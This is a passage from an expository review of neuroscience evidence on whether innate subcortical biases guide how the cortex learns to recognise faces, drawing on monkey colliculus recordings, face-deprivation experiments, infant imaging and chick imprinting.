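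Such a test works better when the baby is surrounded by more faces. In the thought experiment, only about a quarter of the things the crude classifier accepted were faces, because faces were rare. A baby whose relatives hold it most of the day sees many more faces. If 200 of every 1,000 things in view were faces, the same classifier would accept 160 faces (80% of them) and 40 other things (5% of the rest), so four in five of the things it accepted would be faces.

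So the cortex may need some guidance towards faces even if the genome contains little information about them, because a normal environment can supply the rest.

### Shining lights into the womb

Babies can learn a surprising amount in a few hours, so researchers have looked for the preference before birth. Reynolds and Roth describe an exploratory 2017 study in which Reid and colleagues located the fetus by ultrasound and projected a triangle of three lights through the mother's abdomen. Relative to the fetus, the triangle had either two lights at the top, like a face, or two at the bottom. The fetuses moved more in response to the face-like triangle. Reid and colleagues concluded that babies do not need experience after birth to prefer face-like patterns.

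If this is correct, it rules out learning from real faces. But Reynolds and Roth call for validation and replication before drawing strong conclusions, and there are good reasons to be cautious. Light scatters as it passes through skin, muscle and the wall of the uterus, so three separate dots may reach the fetus as one blurred glow, with no triangle to respond to. A fetus also moves for many reasons, and the pattern has the intended orientation only if the researchers judged the fetus's position correctly.

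Even a successful replication of the fetal study would not settle the dispute about top-heavy patterns, because the face-like triangle was also the top-heavy one. A review, *Face detection mechanisms*, recommends that experiments of this kind use both an inverted face and an asymmetric pattern that can show the effects of symmetry and top-heaviness as controls. The fetal study used only the inversion. The evidence from babies in their first hour is much stronger, and it already makes visual learning an unlikely explanation.

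### Cells that respond to faces within 40 milliseconds

Morton and Johnson's theory places Conspec below the cortex, and for a long time the main evidence for this came from an anatomical asymmetry. When a baby looks through one eye, the outer half of what it sees, towards the ear, has a stronger connection to the colliculus than the inner half, towards the nose. Umilta and colleagues showed face-like and inverted patterns to 15 newborns using one eye. In the outer half, the babies turned towards the face-like pattern more often than the inverted one (2.13 times on average, against 1.47). In the inner half there was practically no difference (1.80 against 1.73). This is what one would expect if the direct route from the retina to the colliculus controlled the preference. However, the evidence is indirect, comes from few babies, and assumes that an advantage for the outer half is a reliable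 sign of that route.

Later studies recorded from the colliculus itself, in monkeys. Nguyen, Matsumoto and colleagues (2014), in *Neuronal responses to face-like and facial stimuli in the monkey superior colliculus*, recorded from 605 neurons, of which 216 responded to pictures. The fastest responses were to three dark blobs on a bright oval, almost exactly the pattern Conspec is supposed to detect. *A Prototypical Template for Rapid Face Detection Is Embedded in the Monkey Superior Colliculus* (2020) proposed that the colliculus might be an innate system for detecting faces.

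The most careful recordings are in *Short-latency preference for faces in the primate superior colliculus* (Yu, Katz and colleagues, 2023; published in Neuron in 2024). Two macaques stared at a central point while pictures appeared off to one side. The 150 pictures comprised 30 each of faces, bodies, hands, fruit or vegetables, and manufactured objects. The researchers matched the five groups for contrast, size and fineness of detail, so that a cell could not respond more to faces merely because those pictures were brighter or busier.

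About half of the 222 colliculus neurons that responded to pictures distinguished between the categories 60 milliseconds after a picture appeared, and nearly all of these preferred faces. The preference began at about 40 milliseconds, whereas face-selective regions of the cortex take 80 to 100. The researchers trained a classifier to guess from the neurons' firing whether the monkey was seeing a face. Its accuracy was above chance at 40 milliseconds, reached 80% at 60 and peaked at 92% at 100. In their poster *Processing of facial expressions in primate superior colliculus neurons*, Yu, Katz and Krauzlis (2026) report the same preference in about half of the visually responsive neurons they recorded. Another 10 to 15% of neurons responded differently to different expressions, mostly favouring threat or fear.

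These results indicate that cells in the upper layers of the primate colliculus can together carry a good deal of information about whether a face is present, even though they mostly respond to anything in their part of the visual field. But the early signal is a poor match for Conspec in one respect. Conspec is meant to explain newborns' preference for upright over inverted patterns, yet in the first 80 milliseconds a classifier could distinguish upright from inverted faces with only 59% accuracy, where chance is 50%.

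### The signal seems to come through the cortex

Yu and colleagues tested whether the fast response comes straight from the retina, as they expected. They injected the lateral geniculate nucleus, the thalamic relay to the primary visual cortex (V1), with a drug that temporarily silences neurons, and recorded from 114 colliculus neurons before and during the injection. The direct fibres from the retina to the colliculus should have kept working, so if those fibres carried the response, the colliculus would have kept its preference for faces. Instead, it stopped responding to almost everything the monkey saw. The monkeys also failed to look at 90% of targets in the affected area, up from 13% before the injection. No known fibres run from this relay to the colliculus in primates, so the researchers concluded that the signals normally travel from the retina to the thalamus, on to V1, and then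 down to the colliculus.

They also showed that V1 could supply enough information to detect faces crudely. They built a simple model of V1 from filters that detect edges of various sizes and orientations, then trained a classifier on its output. The classifier separated faces from other objects about 80% of the time. A similar model of the thalamic relay did much worse. A crude face detector therefore needs little more than V1's edges and a rule for which edges indicate a face. However, the classifier learned its rule from examples, and the adult monkeys had seen faces for years, so we can't determine from the recordings whether the monkeys' rule was innate.

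A published reply, *Does face detection in the superior colliculus rely on input from the primary visual cortex?*, offered two reasons to doubt the conclusion. One is blindsight, the ability of some people and animals to respond to visual stimuli after damage to V1. *Phenomenal consciousness* describes Helen, a monkey who seemed completely blind a year after a researcher removed her V1. A graduate student then began to play with her and offer her treats, and within hours she was reaching for pieces of apple. Seven years later she could run around an arena, avoid obstacles and pick peanuts off the floor. If an animal can do this without V1, perhaps its colliculus can also detect faces without V1.

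The other reason is the Sprague effect. The two colliculi inhibit each other, and signals from the cortex normally keep them in balance. If a researcher silences the cortical route on one side, the opposite colliculus may suppress the colliculus on that side, which would then stop responding even though the retina was still sending it useful signals.

Katz, Yu and Krauzlis (2026), in *Visual activity in primate superior colliculus requires geniculostriate input*, tested this second objection. They silenced the thalamic relay on one side, confirmed that the colliculus on that side had stopped responding to pictures, and then silenced the opposite colliculus. The responses did not come back, as they should have if the opposite colliculus had been suppressing them.

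The rest of the study also makes other explanations less likely. With the relay silenced, the responses of 115 neurons to pictures fell by 98%, from 43.3 spikes a second to 0.8. The colliculus still produced its usual bursts of activity before eye movements, so its neurons were able to fire. The loss extended to the uppermost layers, where most fibres from the retina end, and was the same for moving, flickering and looming patterns, which ought to suit those fibres best. When the researchers silenced parts of V1, responses in the colliculus fell by 95% if the silenced part covered the whole picture and by 11% if it barely overlapped the picture.

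However, 15 of the 115 neurons kept a very weak response, which might have come from the retina. In an older study of anaesthetised monkeys, cells in the topmost layer of the colliculus also kept responding after a similar block. Katz and colleagues suggest that anaesthesia, the choice of pictures or the position of the electrodes could explain the difference.

Katz and colleagues do not dismiss blindsight. Their drug worked for a short time, whereas Helen had a year to recover before anyone noticed that she could see. Other researchers have recorded visual responses from the colliculi of monkeys with long-standing damage to V1. The brain may strengthen weak routes over weeks or months, and these need not run directly from the retina to the colliculus. *Early postlesional visuomotor capacity after V1 damage in the macaque* lists other possible routes, including fibres that bypass V1 and run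 from the thalamic relay to a motion-sensitive area of cortex. Blindsight therefore shows what a damaged brain can come to do, but the recordings by Katz and colleagues are much better evidence on the narrower question of how a healthy adult brain normally works.

### What this means for the two-process theory

All of these recordings come from adult monkeys, and the two in the 2026 study were at least 13 years old. Vlad Ayzenberg, a neuroscientist not involved in the research, told The Transmitter (*Newly found circuit through visual cortex powers first look at faces*) that the same result in newborn monkeys would have settled the debate about development. Without it, the theory could still be right about where Conspec is. The retina might drive the colliculus at birth, while V1 is immature, and V1 might take over later. The newborns who preferred faces only in the outer half of the visual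 field fit this possibility. Katz and colleagues also speculate that the direct fibres may matter most while the colliculus is developing, but they are referring to how its map forms, not how it detects faces.

If the colliculus in adult monkeys prefers faces because of signals it receives from V1 and other cortical areas, that preference might be a result of cortical learning and not its cause. Years of experience would already have changed those areas.

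If the newborn's detector does depend on V1, most of the theory still holds. Something would still turn the baby's eyes to faces before it had learned about them, and the rest of the cortex would still learn from what the baby saw. But the signal could no longer be called subcortical, because V1 is part of the cortex and would be helping to select what other cortical areas learn from. Richard Krauzlis, who led the recordings, suggested in the National Eye Institute's *NIH researchers discover new face-detecting brain circuit* that the circuit may drive the development of more advanced face recognition. Part of the evidence on this comes from monkeys that grow up without seeing faces, and from experiments in which Yu, Katz and Krauzlis (2025), in *Contributions of primate superior colliculus to face processing in temporal cortex*, silence the colliculus while recording from a face patch.

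A finding that newborns need V1 to prefer faces would be awkward for Byrnes, who argues that the brain needs a second visual processor because the genome cannot predict what any particular cortical neuron will respond to. An innate circuit that recognised a triangle of eyes and mouth from V1's output would have to be matched to the features that particular V1 neurons detect. A preference for top-heavy patterns would require much less. V1 has an orderly map of the visual field from very early in life, so development could produce a circuit that favours strong activity in the upper part of each object, whatever the individual neurons detect. The finding would therefore make it more plausible that newborns prefer top-heavy patterns in general rather than faces specifically, and Byrnes could keep most of his argument.

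## Whether cortical face areas depend on early looking at faces

According to the two-process theory, newborns look at faces and their cortex learns from what they see. A direct test of the second step would remove a newborn's preference for faces, leave plenty of faces around it, and check whether its cortex still learned to recognise them. No one seems to have done this. Researchers have instead tracked how face areas develop in normal infants and raised monkeys that had no faces to look at.

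### How face patches appear in normal monkeys

Adult macaques have several face patches along the superior temporal sulcus, a deep groove in the temporal lobe. Livingstone, Vincent and colleagues (2017), in *Development of the macaque face-patch system*, scanned four infants as they grew up among other monkeys. By about 200 days, the infants had patches that responded more to photographs of monkey faces than of objects, and these patches stayed in the same places afterward.

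At about one month, these places already responded more to films of monkeys grooming each other than to films of traffic or landscapes. The faces were probably not the reason, because the response was not significantly weaker when the researchers pixelated them. As the monkeys grew, the response to objects declined but the response to faces did not, so the patches seem to have become selective mostly by losing their response to other things. Scans may miss the beginning of this process, because earlier electrode studies found single neurons that preferred faces in monkeys only 39 days old.

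The researchers also looked for a preference for faces below the cortex. The pulvinar responded to faces, scrambled faces and objects with no preference among them at any age, and the amygdala, a structure involved in emotion, showed no significant response to any of them. This counts against the idea that either structure guides the cortex's learning about faces. But the comparison did not include the superior colliculus, where Morton and Johnson placed Conspec, their innate face detector.

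### Monkeys raised without faces

In *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*, Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017) raised three rhesus macaques by hand for about a year without letting them see a real face. The carers wore welders' masks, and a curtain hid the other monkeys in the room, although the infants could hear and smell them. The carers played with the infants several times a day and gave them toys and furry surrogate mothers that moved when the infants did. The infants saw no faces for their first 90 days, and after that saw them only in test pictures, during sessions that took up at most two hours a week. Four other macaques grew up normally for comparison.

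In the scanner, the monkeys saw blocks of pictures of faces, hands and objects. The normal monkeys had four or five face patches in the usual places. The deprived monkeys' responses to faces were absent, or weak and inconsistent between sessions. They responded strongly to hands. On average, 311 of the cubic-millimetre units in the scan of this groove responded more to hands than to objects, compared with 202 in the normal monkeys. The deprived monkeys also had patches for bodies and scenes in roughly the normal locations, and their maps of the visual field were normal. The missing experience had therefore impaired only the responses to faces, the one category they had never properly seen.

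The researchers also tracked the monkeys' eyes while they looked at photographs for three seconds each, and analysed the 19 photographs with prominent faces and hands. All four normal monkeys looked more at the faces than at the hands. They did this long before their face patches appeared, so they did not need face patches to be drawn to faces. All three deprived monkeys looked more at the hands. In photographs with neither, the two groups looked at much the same things, mainly edges and small dark regions.

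The scans show that a macaque must see faces to form face patches, or at least to keep them. A critic could argue that face patches develop before birth and wither if the animal sees no faces. Arcaro and colleagues reply that this theory is close to unfalsifiable. That seems too strong, because scans of normal infants could have detected an innate patch before it withered. Those scans showed no such patch at one month, which makes withering less likely.

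However, the scans don't show that the cortex needs an innate preference for faces, because the masks hid the faces but didn't change the preference.

### Sugita's monkeys

Arcaro and colleagues concluded from the gaze results that the preference for looking at faces is learned, but an earlier study seems to have found the opposite. In *Face perception in monkeys reared with no exposure to faces*, Sugita (2008) kept infant monkeys from seeing any face for between 6 and 24 months. When he first tested them with photographs, they preferred both human and monkey faces to other things, and could tell individual faces of either species apart. He then let them see only human faces or only monkey faces for a month. Afterwards they were good at telling apart faces of the species they had seen, but had trouble regaining the ability with the other. McKone, Crookes and Kanwisher (2008) used findings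 of this kind to argue against the traditional view that face recognition develops mainly through experience.

Arcaro and colleagues re-examined Sugita's statistics and concluded that his study does not support an innate bias. His deprived monkeys looked at faces more than at objects on average, but the difference was not significant, and neither was the evidence that they could tell faces apart. Both results were significant in his normal monkeys. The study is weaker evidence than its abstract suggests, but a non-significant difference is not evidence that the deprived monkeys had no preference. Nor does a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in the other show that the groups differ.

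The two studies also compared faces with different things. Sugita's monkeys chose between faces and objects, whereas Arcaro and colleagues compared how much their monkeys looked at faces and at hands. Those monkeys had been fed and played with by hand every day of their lives, so they could have had a mild unlearned interest in faces and still looked more at hands because they had learned that hands were important.

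Species may also matter. Sugita used Japanese macaques, and *Face processing in animal models*, a review, suggests that they respond differently from rhesus macaques to the faces of other species. The review also cites work on three-week-old rhesus macaques raised without seeing faces, which seemed to have a coarse representation of faces. If so, rhesus macaques, the species Arcaro and colleagues studied, have some representation of faces before they see any.

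A newborn preference for faces might have faded by 90 days, so Arcaro and colleagues may have tested too late to see it. *Social Origins of Cortical Face Areas* (Powell, Kosakowski and Saxe, 2018) treats 450 days in a macaque as comparable to five years in a child, which would make a 90-day-old macaque comparable to a one-year-old. Human babies' tendency to follow face-like patterns declines in their second month. Monkeys' early preferences can also reverse. *Experience-dependent changes in the development of face preferences in infant rhesus monkeys* (Parr, Murphy and colleagues) reports that infants at first preferred faces of their own species to those of others, but later showed the opposite preference. But age can't explain the conflict with Sugita's results, because his monkeys were even older when they first saw a face.

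The studies' results seem most likely to differ because hands were the competitor and Sugita's effect was weak. Showing face-deprived rhesus infants pictures of faces and objects, without hands, in their first weeks would do much to settle the question. The studies agree more than their titles suggest. Sugita did not scan for face patches, and normal infants recognise individual faces long before scans can find any patches, so his monkeys could have told faces apart without having them.

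### Maps and habits in place of a template

If no innate circuit specifies what a face looks like, something else must explain why face patches form in nearly the same place in every macaque. Arcaro and colleagues begin their explanation with the newborn's map of the visual field, which has a bias towards curved shapes at the centre of gaze.

The infant then learns to look at faces because doing so is rewarding. Since it looks directly at them, faces repeatedly activate the part of the map that represents the centre of gaze. Neurons there that respond to features of faces fire together and strengthen their connections, and they compete with their neighbours for territory. After some months, a cluster of neurons responds more strongly to faces than to other things. Scenes fill the edges of the visual field, and scene patches do form in the part of the map that represents those edges.

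This account predicts the experiment's result, because the process it describes requires seeing faces. It also explains why literate people develop an area for written words in a consistent place, even though such an area cannot have evolved. Its weak point is that it must explain the normal monkeys' very early interest in faces without relying on face patches.

Part of the reason may be an attraction to something much simpler than a face. *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* reports that monkeys also tend to fixate small round parts of objects when no face is present. A monkey with this tendency would often look at eyes, and could then learn that looking at them is rewarding.

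### Social motivation or general principles

Powell and colleagues accept that maps and low-level features contribute to face areas, but doubt that these fully explain them. If it were enough for a stimulus to be curved and often in the centre of gaze, hands should have taken over the face patches of the deprived monkeys, and in their view this didn't happen. They concede that other differences between hands and faces might explain this. They also point out that human infants respond to faces more strongly in the right half of the brain, whereas the maps are symmetrical. Their most important objection is that the account doesn't explain why infants want to look at faces.

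They themselves propose that infants look at faces to take part in enjoyable exchanges, in which an adult smiles or speaks in response to what the baby does. The medial prefrontal cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, responds to such exchanges from early in infancy. It might shape the face areas indirectly, by leading the baby to look at faces. Or it might have connections to particular parts of the visual cortex that boost their responses to faces, and those parts would then become face areas.

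Livingstone, Arcaro and Schade reply in *Cortex Is Cortex* that the same general processes that organise the primary visual cortex are enough to produce face areas. They also say that Powell and colleagues misread them on hands. In their account, hands had become the preferred category in the usual face region of the deprived monkeys, although the response to hands was stronger deeper in the groove, as it is in normal monkeys. Both descriptions fit the data, so the hand responses are a poor test of either theory. The reply doesn't address the difference between the two halves of the brain.

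Livingstone and colleagues have a better argument against the proposed connections, which is that the face patches in macaques are less strongly connected to the medial prefrontal cortex than the surrounding cortex is. This counts against the version in which the prefrontal cortex boosts face areas directly, but not against the indirect version. They more or less accept the indirect version, since they agree that social experience rewards infants for looking at faces and that this looking then shapes the cortex.

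The two sides therefore largely agree on how the cortex learns, and differ mainly on whether social brain areas also act on the visual cortex directly. Livingstone and colleagues, who argue hardest against innate knowledge of faces, concede that their model does not explain the earliest looking at faces. They suggest that it comes from a general bias towards high-contrast things in the upper visual field, probably involving the superior colliculus, so they too think a subcortical bias may start the process. They say they support the two-process theory without its face template.

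Powell and colleagues' proposal also requires something to make a responsive face pleasant to a baby that has learned almost nothing. On Byrnes's account, the Steering Subsystem would do this by supplying a reward, in addition to directing the eyes. The experiments with masks did not test this, because the deprived monkeys still had playful, responsive carers and seem to have become interested in the carers' hands.

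### Face responses in human infants

Saxe and Kosakowski (2025) argue that the cortex's face areas appear early and together. If the cortex learned about faces slowly, from months of looking, we would expect these areas to appear late, starting with those nearest the input from the eyes.

Saxe and Kosakowski's main evidence comes from scans of 65 awake infants aged two to nine months, who watched films of faces, hands and feet, moving toys, and landscapes. They looked at three regions that respond to faces in adults for different reasons. The fusiform face area, on the underside of the temporal lobe, mostly responds to what a face looks like. A region in the superior temporal sulcus responds to moving faces and to voices, and one in the medial prefrontal cortex responds to people who matter to the viewer. All three responded more to faces than to the other films even in infants under five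 months, and none clearly developed before the others. In 37 of the infants, selectivity rose slightly with age in every region, but the increases were not statistically significant, so gradual improvement remains possible.

The group's longer report, *Cortical Face-Selective Responses Emerge Early in Human Infancy* (2024), adds that the youngest infants showed no such preference in the occipital face area. This region is further back and closer to the input from the eyes, so it would develop first if face areas simply developed from back to front.

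These findings are still new, and earlier results from the same laboratory were different. A 2017 study of a few infants aged four to six months found no region that responded more to faces than to objects. A later conference abstract by Kosakowski, Cohen and colleagues, *Face Selectivity in Social (But Not Perceptual) Areas of the Infant Brain*, reported this stronger response in only some of the regions. Babies move a lot in scanners, and each one provides little usable data, so it isn't surprising that larger samples have given different results.

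Rekow, Arya and colleagues (2026) found evidence for the same conclusion using a different method. In *Emergence of Neural Face Selectivity in Infants Younger Than 4 Months Old*, they recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 46 infants aged about two to six and a half months. The infants saw six pictures a second, and every sixth picture was a face. If an infant's brain responds differently to faces than to the other pictures, it should produce a signal that repeats exactly once a second.

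The researchers showed infants one set of pictures from earlier studies and a new set with larger, brighter items against smoother backgrounds. The younger half of the infants, who averaged 100 days old, showed a clear face signal with the new pictures but no detectable one with the old. Some earlier studies may therefore have failed to find face responses at this age because the infants could not see the pictures well enough.

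The infants may still have been responding to some simpler feature of the new faces. Rekow and colleagues ruled this out in adults with scrambled pictures that kept the colours and brightness of the originals. The face signal almost vanished, but they did not show the scrambled pictures to the infants. The method also can't show which part of the cortex produced the signal, let alone whether the infants had learned to produce it.

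### A quick handover

These results are hard to reconcile with a slow handover, in which subcortical circuits guide the baby for years while the cortex learns, but they do not rule out a quick one. The youngest infants in these studies were about two months old, the age at which Morton and Johnson thought Conlern, their learned cortical system, began to influence where babies look. The guided learner in the invented example needed only 67 hours of looking, and a two-month-old has had time for that.

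Reynolds and Roth describe a response to moving faces that increased with newborns' age in hours, so cortical learning may start within days of birth. But the increase could also come from the brain maturing by the hour, regardless of what the baby sees.

The human and macaque timetables are hard to reconcile. By Powell and colleagues' conversion, the 200 days that macaques need to form face patches correspond to more than two human years, yet human infants seem to show face selectivity at two months. Different tests may explain part of the gap. The human infants watched films of faces and toys, while the scans that dated the macaques' patches used still photographs. The films shown to the macaques early on compared faces with scenes, so they could not have revealed a preference for faces over moving objects. The two species may also differ in when face selectivity develops.

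Powell and colleagues would expect the early selectivity in the medial prefrontal cortex, but it doesn't show that this region guides the others. Saxe and Kosakowski leave open whether the three regions develop independently, influence each other, or are guided by the social ones.

### Silencing the colliculus while recording from a face patch

The colliculus might also affect the cortex's response to faces long after the cortex has learned about them. In a 2025 conference abstract, Yu and colleagues report that they recorded neurons in one macaque face patch before and while they inactivated the superior colliculus. The neurons became significantly less selective for faces during the inactivation. The loss occurred mostly for faces in the part of the visual field that the inactivation affected, and was greatest between about 70 and 140 milliseconds after a picture appeared. Neurons that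 preferred bodies also became less selective, but by less.

The result comes from a brief report and concerns ongoing processing in monkeys that already had face patches, so it doesn't show that the patches needed the colliculus to form. The researchers suggest, plausibly, that the colliculus helps the cortex prioritise objects in view, especially faces. Inactivating it would then be rather like making the monkey inattentive to one side. If the finding holds up, the mature cortex still relies on the colliculus to some extent. But selectivity fell without disappearing, so the face patch presumably kept most of what it had learned.

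### People blind from birth

People blind from birth cannot turn towards a face by sight and get no images of faces to learn from. They still learn languages, form close relationships, and succeed in professions that demand a great deal of reasoning. The cortex therefore does not need visual orienting to faces to become generally capable.

Imaging suggests that in people blind from birth, the parts of the cortex that would normally serve vision keep much of their usual organisation. Arcaro and Livingstone report that the layout of the visual maps persists, and that regions of the temporal lobe still respond selectively to categories, including faces, when information arrives through other senses. In one example that Livingstone and colleagues discuss, the "face" activity was a response to whistling.

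The deprived monkeys could see almost everything except faces and formed no face patches, yet people who see nothing have something like a face area. This is harder to explain than the general intelligence. The region may have an innate connection with social parts of the brain, which would fit Powell and colleagues' account. Livingstone and colleagues prefer to explain the face area in blind people by the brain's capacity to change with experience, together with general connections between sensory maps. We can't tell from the monkey study which explanation is right, because the researchers tested the deprived monkeys only with pictures. The monkeys had heard other monkeys all their lives, and their face regions might have responded to calls.

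Blindness also leaves other sources of guidance intact. A blind baby hears its mother's voice and feels her touch, and its brainstem can turn it towards sounds. Innate reactions to voices or touch might do for it what looking at faces does for a sighted baby. Blindness therefore shows that general intelligence does not require this particular visual reflex, but every child may still need some innate social signal, through whichever senses are available.

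### Which kind of need the evidence supports

The strongest of the four claims about need would be that the cortex never becomes capable of much without an innate pull towards faces. Congenital blindness rules this out for a visual pull, because people born blind become capable without ever seeing a face. The face-deprived monkeys are consistent with this, since they were lively and curious and joined groups of other young monkeys without trouble after the experiment. However, they may have had the pull and lacked only the faces.

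No one has yet proven the narrower claim that the cortex needs the innate pull toward faces to become good at recognising them. Macaques clearly need to see faces to develop face patches, but a baby can see plenty of faces without looking for them. Powell and colleagues note that human and macaque mothers often hold their infants face to face. This raises the share of useful views in the formula for learning time before any innate signal has acted.

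There are signs that cortical face areas must develop within a critical period, which could make a helpful innate signal necessary. Arcaro and Livingstone report that when the deprived monkeys later saw faces, their face-selective regions never became as strong as those of normal monkeys. They suggest that a critical period had closed, or that the monkeys' visual experience still differed too much from normal. If there is a critical period, an infant whose mother holds it every day seems unlikely to miss it, with or without an innate preference for faces, but an infant that sees few faces might.

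The evidence best fits the claim that early orienting makes learning faces faster and more reliable. Early orienting probably also affects what the visual cortex specialises in. The face-deprived monkeys' cortex specialised in hands, bodies and scenes, and was otherwise normal. This is roughly what we would expect from the ceiling-lights thought experiment if guidance determines what a cortex learns about but has little effect on how much it can learn. The comparison is indirect, though, because the monkeys lacked faces, not guidance. Measuring how much the guidance itself contributes would require disabling early orienting in an animal surrounded by faces.

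## Filial imprinting in chicks

No one has removed a young monkey's interest in faces while leaving it surrounded by them, but experiments on chicks have come closer. A chick can hatch in darkness and walk soon afterwards, so experimenters can control what it sees from the start and measure what it approaches. Chicks have one mechanism that attracts them to anything resembling a hen and another for learning what a particular object looks like. Researchers have disabled each while largely sparing the other.

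Filial imprinting is the process by which a young animal learns the features of an object just by being exposed to it, and then stays close to that object in preference to others. The object is normally its mother. *Functional MRI of imprinting memory in awake newborn domestic chicks* credits Douglas Spalding with first describing imprinting and Konrad Lorenz with making it famous.

### A red box and a running wheel

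In a typical experiment, chicks hatch in a dark incubator and have seen nothing when training begins. The experimenter places each chick in a running wheel in front of a conspicuous object, often a red box or a blue cylinder that rotates and glows from inside. Some chicks see the box and others the cylinder, in case one is more attractive than the other. Later, each chick chooses between the two. McCabe (2026), in *Filial Imprinting*, describes the usual measure:

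preference score = 100 × (approach to the familiar object) / (approach to both objects)

A chick that runs only towards the familiar object scores 100, and one that favours neither scores 50.

Fifteen minutes of training is enough to produce a preference that lasts at least two days. An hour of training gives about the same score but makes the preference harder to disturb if the chick then spends time with the other object. Sleep also affects the preference. In one experiment, chicks that could rest in the dark for six hours soon after training averaged about 85 at the end. Others, whose wheels were turned briefly every half hour during that period and who rested later, averaged about 56, which was not detectably different from no preference.

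With more exposure, a chick can learn finer details. After four 50-minute sessions with a stuffed jungle fowl (the chicken's wild ancestor), chicks could tell it from another stuffed fowl with similar plumage. Early in training, chicks briefly prefer something slightly different from what they have seen. With a real hen, this would encourage a chick to look at her from new angles.

### Removing the learner, then the bias

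Much of this learning depends on the intermediate and medial mesopallium (IMM), which older papers call the IMHV. It lies in the pallium, the upper part of a bird's forebrain. *Molecular mechanisms of memory in imprinting* estimates that it makes up about 3% of the forebrain's volume. If researchers remove it from both sides of the brain before training, the chick does not imprint. McCabe reports that none of the removal experiments found side effects on other behaviour.

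The IMM seems to store whatever pattern reaches it. Researchers stimulated it in chicks with electrical pulses, at either 1.5 or 4.5 per second, for a total of five hours. When the chicks later saw flashing lights, they approached the one that flashed at the rate they had been stimulated. Stimulating two visual areas of the forebrain did not have this effect. The artificial signal therefore replaced the sight of an object, at least for a feature as simple as flash rate.

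The first sign of a second mechanism was that removing the IMM eliminated learned preferences for coloured boxes and cylinders, but only partly eliminated the preference of chicks trained on a stuffed jungle fowl (McCabe, 2019, *Visual Imprinting in Birds*). Later experiments showed that some preference remained because chicks approach a stuffed fowl even if they have never seen one, and this unlearned preference does not depend on the IMM. Gabriel Horn and his colleagues, including Johan Bolhuis and Mark Johnson, did much of this work.

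The unlearned preference can also compete with a learned one. Matsushima, Izumi and Vallortigara (2024), in *The domestic chick as an animal model of autism spectrum disorder*, describe chicks that were trained on an artificial object but gradually came to prefer a stuffed hen. The chicks had probably not forgotten the object, because McCabe describes experiments in which chicks imprinted on one object, switched to a second, and eventually preferred the first again.

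Other researchers have produced the opposite pattern with valproic acid, an epilepsy drug that raises the risk of autism when a fetus is exposed to it. *Embryonic Exposure to Valproic Acid Impairs Social Predispositions of Newly-Hatched Chicks* reports that chicks exposed to the drug in the egg had weaker unlearned social preferences but could still imprint on artificial objects. The 29 treated and 26 untreated chicks both preferred the familiar object, with no significant difference between the groups. The untreated chicks scored only about 64, so the test could have missed a modest loss of learning. The drug also reaches the whole embryo, so the result does not show which circuit produces the bias. Still, because removing the IMM impairs learning and spares the bias, the two results together are good evidence that learning and the bias are separate mechanisms.

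Each mechanism makes up for a weakness in the other. The unlearned preference has to be broad because development cannot specify what a chick's own mother will look like. A chick with only this preference would follow any hen, and chicks will approach a stuffed duck or even a stuffed polecat, a predator. A chick with only the learning mechanism might become attached to the first conspicuous thing it saw. When a chick has both, the preference brings it to roughly the right kind of object, and the learning mechanism stores the details of the individual. McCabe suggests that a crude preference is good enough because a lost chick normally has more chickens than predators around it.

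### What attracts an inexperienced chick

Researchers took a stuffed jungle fowl apart and displayed the pieces in different arrangements to find out what the chicks were responding to. They found that it was the head and neck, and later work narrowed this down to the arrangement of the eyes and beak.

Chicks also prefer certain kinds of movement. Matsushima and colleagues describe tests with about a dozen points of light that move like the joints of a walking animal. Chicks that have seen nothing before show a fairly small preference for this "biological motion" over other moving dots, and they prefer it upright to upside down. They are also drawn to objects that start moving by themselves or change speed unpredictably. Most animals move in these ways, but few other things near a nest do, so a chick could find its mother without detailed information about what a hen looks like.

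Some of these preferences need a trigger. Chicks that sit quietly in a dark incubator do not develop the preference for a stuffed fowl, but the mild stress of handling is enough to produce it. Similarly, watching moving dots strengthens the preference for biological motion, even if the dots move at random. Matsushima and colleagues call this induction permissive and the learned preference instructive, because the latter depends on the colour and shape of the object the chick saw.

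If the attraction to hens emerges only after a chick has become attached to something, it comes too late to guide that first learning. Matsushima and colleagues suggest that the preference for biological motion appears first and guides the initial learning. The attraction to hens may also emerge earlier than that. *Newborn chicks show inherited variability in early social predispositions for hen-like stimuli* reports that chicks of three breeds preferred a stuffed hen to a scrambled one in the first five minutes of the test. The breeds diverged only later in the test, which suggests that genes affect how long the preference lasts.

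There is direct evidence that the motion bias helps imprinting. Chicks imprinted more strongly on displays of biological motion than on other moving displays. The chicks with the strongest preference for biological motion also imprinted best, but this correlation could reflect that some chicks were more alert than others. The first finding is more convincing because the researchers chose what each chick saw.

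### Where the bias might be computed

Since removing the IMM leaves the attraction to hens in place, some other region must produce it. *The Evolution of Social Orienting* argues that the route from the retina to the optic tectum, the bird's equivalent of the superior colliculus, does so. Its main argument is that damage to several parts of the forebrain had impaired learning but had not affected the attraction to other chickens. This is an argument by elimination, so its strength depends on which regions researchers have tested.

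A more direct test did not support a role for the tectum. Researchers measured c-fos, a protein that neurons make when they have been active, in chicks that preferred a stuffed fowl to a scrambled one and in chicks with the opposite preference. McCabe reports that c-fos levels in the tectum did not differ between the groups, but the IMM was more active in chicks that preferred the scrambled fowl. However, c-fos shows roughly how many cells have been active, not what they responded to. If the tectum detected hens equally well in both groups, its c-fos levels would be the same, and the difference in preference could arise at a later stage of processing.

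The attraction to lifelike movement seems to involve other regions. Seeing a live chick, or an object that changed speed, increased c-fos in the septum, deep in the forebrain, and in the preoptic area, which is closely connected with the hypothalamus. Chicks may therefore have several biases in different circuits, and evidence about where one lies may not apply to the others.

In *Innate face-selectivity in the brain of young domestic chicks*, Kobylkov, Rosa-Salva and colleagues (2024) looked for neurons that respond to faces. They raised six chicks in cages with non-reflective walls, and everyone who handled the chicks wore a black mask. When the chicks were 8 to 12 days old, they recorded from 540 neurons while the birds looked at dots inside the outline of a head. In one pattern, three dots formed a triangle, with two eyes above a beak. Other patterns included the triangle upside down,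 three dots in a line, and parts of the face alone.

Of the 540 neurons, 43 responded differently to the face pattern than to all the other patterns, usually by firing more. When the researchers shuffled the labels on their data, about 20 neurons passed the same test. So almost half of the 43 may have passed by chance, though the statistical evidence was stronger on average for the real set than for the shuffled one. A classifier that used the activity of these neurons identified the face pattern 42% of the time, compared with 9% for guessing.

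The results also bear on the dispute about top-heavy patterns in human newborns. Kobylkov and colleagues point out that their line of dots was as top-heavy as the face pattern, yet the face neurons responded less to it. So a general preference for more detail at the top doesn't explain these neurons' selectivity in chicks.

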